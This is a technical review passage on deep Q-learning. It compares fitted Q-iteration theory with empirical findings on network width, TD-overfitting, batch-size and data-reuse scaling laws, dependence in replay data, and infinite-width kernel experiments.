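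An appendix argues that unbounded divergence is impossible if the samples cover every state-action pair and the projection does not expand mean-square distances. But the two-state example with equal sampling meets both conditions and still diverges at γ = 0.9. The argument relies on a theorem that assumes bounded regression errors, which the two conditions don't guarantee. The low divergence rate is therefore an empirical finding about these networks and problems.

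To isolate the effect of the function class, the study ran FQI with exact Bellman images at all state-action pairs and compared its final error with that of a direct fit to Q*. With small networks, FQI often ended much further from Q* than the direct fit did, so the networks could represent a better answer than repeated projection reached. This supports the theoretical distinction between realizability and completeness. The difference in error was much smaller for large networks.

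Sampling error also mattered. To keep earlier fits from affecting later targets, the study took a fixed sequence of Q-functions from one training run and refitted each target with different amounts of data. More data reduced the error on new samples. Data from a replay memory gave the lowest error under the current policy's distribution, even though other policies had collected much of it.

With 32 new samples per round, an intermediate number of gradient steps gave the best returns. Stopping each regression at the lowest true Bellman error, which a learner cannot normally compute, improved returns modestly. Exact fitting is convenient to assume in a proof, but minimising the loss on a small sample can make the policy worse. Large networks also overfitted, but they still outperformed small ones because the bias of a small function class did more harm than overfitting.

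Moving targets were a smaller problem. The study replaced TQ with αTQ + (1 − α)Q to make the targets move more slowly. Full updates (α = 1) usually converged fastest and gave the best results. Slower updates were slightly better only for the two smallest networks, with 4 and 16 neurons per layer.

The results on coverage depended on whether there was sampling error. With exact Bellman images, weightings that spread over many state-action pairs gave the highest returns. With replay data and 64 neurons per layer, uniform weighting reached 0.25 of the expert's return, while weighting by the current policy's distribution reached 0.39. One plausible reason is that reweighting a limited sample towards rare pairs increases the variance, as it did in the experiments of van der Laan and Kallus.

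### Width and bootstrapped targets

These results favour large networks, but according to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simply making a Q-network wider or deeper often worsens performance through overfitting, unstable optimisation and loss of plasticity (the ability to fit new targets). Later architectures reduce these problems by normalising features or weights, adding residual connections, or randomly removing connections before training.

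In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) used two such architectures to study width on simulated robotics tasks. They varied the width from 256 to 4,096 neurons, the batch size from 4 to 4,096 transitions, and the number of gradient updates per collected transition from 1 to 8. Because the actions are continuous, an actor network chooses them in place of an exact maximization over the Q-values.

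Fu and colleagues measured the TD error, the squared gap between Q and its target, on training transitions and on held-out ones. On a task in which a humanoid robot crawls, wider networks had lower errors on both. Larger batches, which make the gradient less noisy, also reduced the training error, but at widths 256 and 512 they often left the held-out error unchanged or raised it. They call this TD-overfitting. Their explanation is that a small network cannot adjust the values of different state-action pairs separately, so fitting some targets more closely distorts the values that later targets use.

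To test this, they trained a second, passive Q-network that only fitted the main network's targets and had no influence on them. When the main network had width 512, even a passive network of width 2,048 had high held-out error. When the main network had width 2,048, passive networks of width 512 or 1,024 fitted its targets well. The width of the network that produced the targets therefore mattered more than the width of the network that fitted them.

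This finding bears on the approximation premise, particularly completeness, because it concerns the whole sequence of targets rather than Q* alone. However, the passive network's error only measures how easy the targets are to fit. A constant target would be easy to fit but could still be wrong, and Fu and colleagues had no exact Q* to compare with. Wide networks needed less data to reach a given return, which is better evidence that they help.

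The best batch size increased with width and decreased with the number of updates per transition. For model size N and σ updates per transition, Fu and colleagues fit it as

B = a / (σ^α · (1 + b·N^(−β))),

with positive constants a, b, α and β. The formula levels off as N grows, so even a very wide network has a largest useful batch. Its average relative error was 48.9%, but performance was not very sensitive to the exact value. Batches 8 to 16 times too large required 1.30 times as much data, and batches 8 to 16 times too small required 1.52 times as much.

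A Q-network can also be too small. *FERPO* (2026) reduced the Q-network's width from 124 to 62 on a humanoid walking task, and the average return fell from 23.04 to 6.29 for one algorithm and from 22.12 to 4.19 for another. This also suggests that approximation matters, but each average came from only two runs, and the experiment does not show what caused the error.

### Data reuse

FQI theory gives the number of samples a learner needs if it fits them fully. In practice, that number also depends on how many updates the learner makes with them. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman et al., 2025) measured this trade-off for three algorithms at fixed network size. The data needed to reach a given return fell as a power of the number of updates per transition, down to a nonzero minimum. Achieving this required smaller batches and lower learning rates as updates per transition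 increased, because overfitting otherwise worsened.

Fu and colleagues added width to this law. With D as the number of transitions needed for a fixed return,

D = D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β,

where the constants differ from those in the batch-size formula and depend on the task and the return. The average relative error was 10.0% on the settings used for the fit and 18.0% on larger ones. For a given amount of computation, increasing only the width required 1.11 times as much data as increasing width and reuse together, and increasing only reuse required 1.26 times as much.

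The law shows that extra width has diminishing returns, since the last term disappears as N grows but the other two remain. It does not test the rates in the theorems, because it contains neither the error ε nor the state dimension d.

*Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, reports that reusing each transition for many updates makes agents overfit their early experience and lose plasticity. Normalisation allows more reuse. One method that combines two forms of normalisation scaled reliably to 5 updates per transition, and another that normalises the output features reached 32. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) attributes instability to interactions between the targets, the noisy regression and the changing parameters, so correcting only one of them may not be enough.

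### Dependence in replay data

Halgryn and colleagues tested the assumption that samples are independent on three standard tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), crossing a slippery grid (FrozenLake) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Their Q-networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained on batches of 128 transitions.

They estimated how much the current state-action pair predicts the pair k steps later. For each pair, the estimator finds the 20 most similar pairs in the sequence and compares the distribution of pairs k steps after them with the distribution k steps after all pairs. The difference is the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The estimator then takes the largest difference and subtracts the value obtained after shuffling the data.

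Halgryn and colleagues applied the estimator to 500 episodes per task under a fixed trained policy and to the batches drawn during training. The batches showed roughly exponential decay even in CartPole, where the trajectories did not, so the researchers conclude that their block sampler can greatly weaken the dependence in the trajectory.

The estimator produces some of this decay. At lag k, a batch of 128 contains only 128 − k usable pairs. At k = 107, 21 pairs remain, so the 20 neighbours of each pair are all the other pairs. The two distributions then coincide, and the estimate is zero regardless of the true dependence. Halgryn and colleagues identify this cut-off as an artefact, but the estimate also shrinks before it, as the neighbours become a larger share of the sample. In CartPole, the corresponding cut-off for trajectories is at lag 479, so the two curves are not directly comparable.

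The sampler's settings are also ambiguous. The paper gives the block and gap lengths as 2 and 42 in one place, but its definitions imply the reverse. A batch spans 134 consecutive steps with blocks of 42 and gaps of 2, but almost 2,800 with the lengths swapped. The results come from a single training run per task. They show that independence fails, but they are weaker evidence for the exponential decay that the theorem assumes.

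### An infinitely wide network on a grid

The grid-world experiments of St-Arnaud and colleagues come closest to the kernel theory because they replace the trained Q-network with an exact formula for an infinitely wide network. The agent earns 0.2 for picking up a key, 0.4 for unlocking a door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also gains 0.01 for each step towards its next target and loses 0.01 for each step away.

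The training loss quickly returns to nearly zero, as the exact-fitting assumption predicts for a fixed kernel, but this does not show whether a finite network would behave the same way.

Their exploration experiment used standard DQN code, with the formula used only to suggest state-action pairs to add to the replay memory, so the higher scores are mainly evidence about coverage. The solver works like a generative model because it can produce any valid arrangement of the grid, including ones the agent has not reached, and obtain the reward there. Even the best average score, 1.02, was well below the 1.6 available from the three main rewards.

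### Finite width, moving features and changing data

Practical networks are far narrower than the kernel theorems require. With constants set to 1, the bound of Cai and colleagues required about 3·10¹⁹ neurons, while the widest networks of Fu and colleagues had 4,096 per layer. Many practical networks are also not overparameterised. For example, the LunarLander network of Halgryn and colleagues has about 69,000 parameters and a replay memory of up to a million transitions. By contrast, a single layer connecting 4,096 neurons to another 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, more than the number of transitions in that memory.

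Even networks with enough parameters to fit their targets exactly rarely do so, because the targets change before training is complete. In the Atari experiments, the target network stayed frozen for 2,500 agent steps, and the main network trained on 32 transitions every four steps. One round of FQI therefore used only 625 updates and 20,000 sampled transitions, equal to 2% of a full replay memory.

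Loss of plasticity is a sign that the features change during training, because a network with a fixed kernel fits new targets on the same inputs as quickly at the end of training as at the start. Changes in the features can also help, as in the two-state example with the extra parameter, but the kernel theorems cover neither this benefit nor the loss of plasticity.

The data also change, because the agent keeps collecting transitions with new policies. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* found little connection between the size of these changes and the return, but the learner in that experiment had exact targets for every state-action pair, so a new policy could not reach states for which it lacked targets. Rybkin and colleagues, whose agents learned from limited experience, list the same changes as a cause of overfitting, because a low error on stored transitions does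 not guarantee a low error on the states that the next policy visits.
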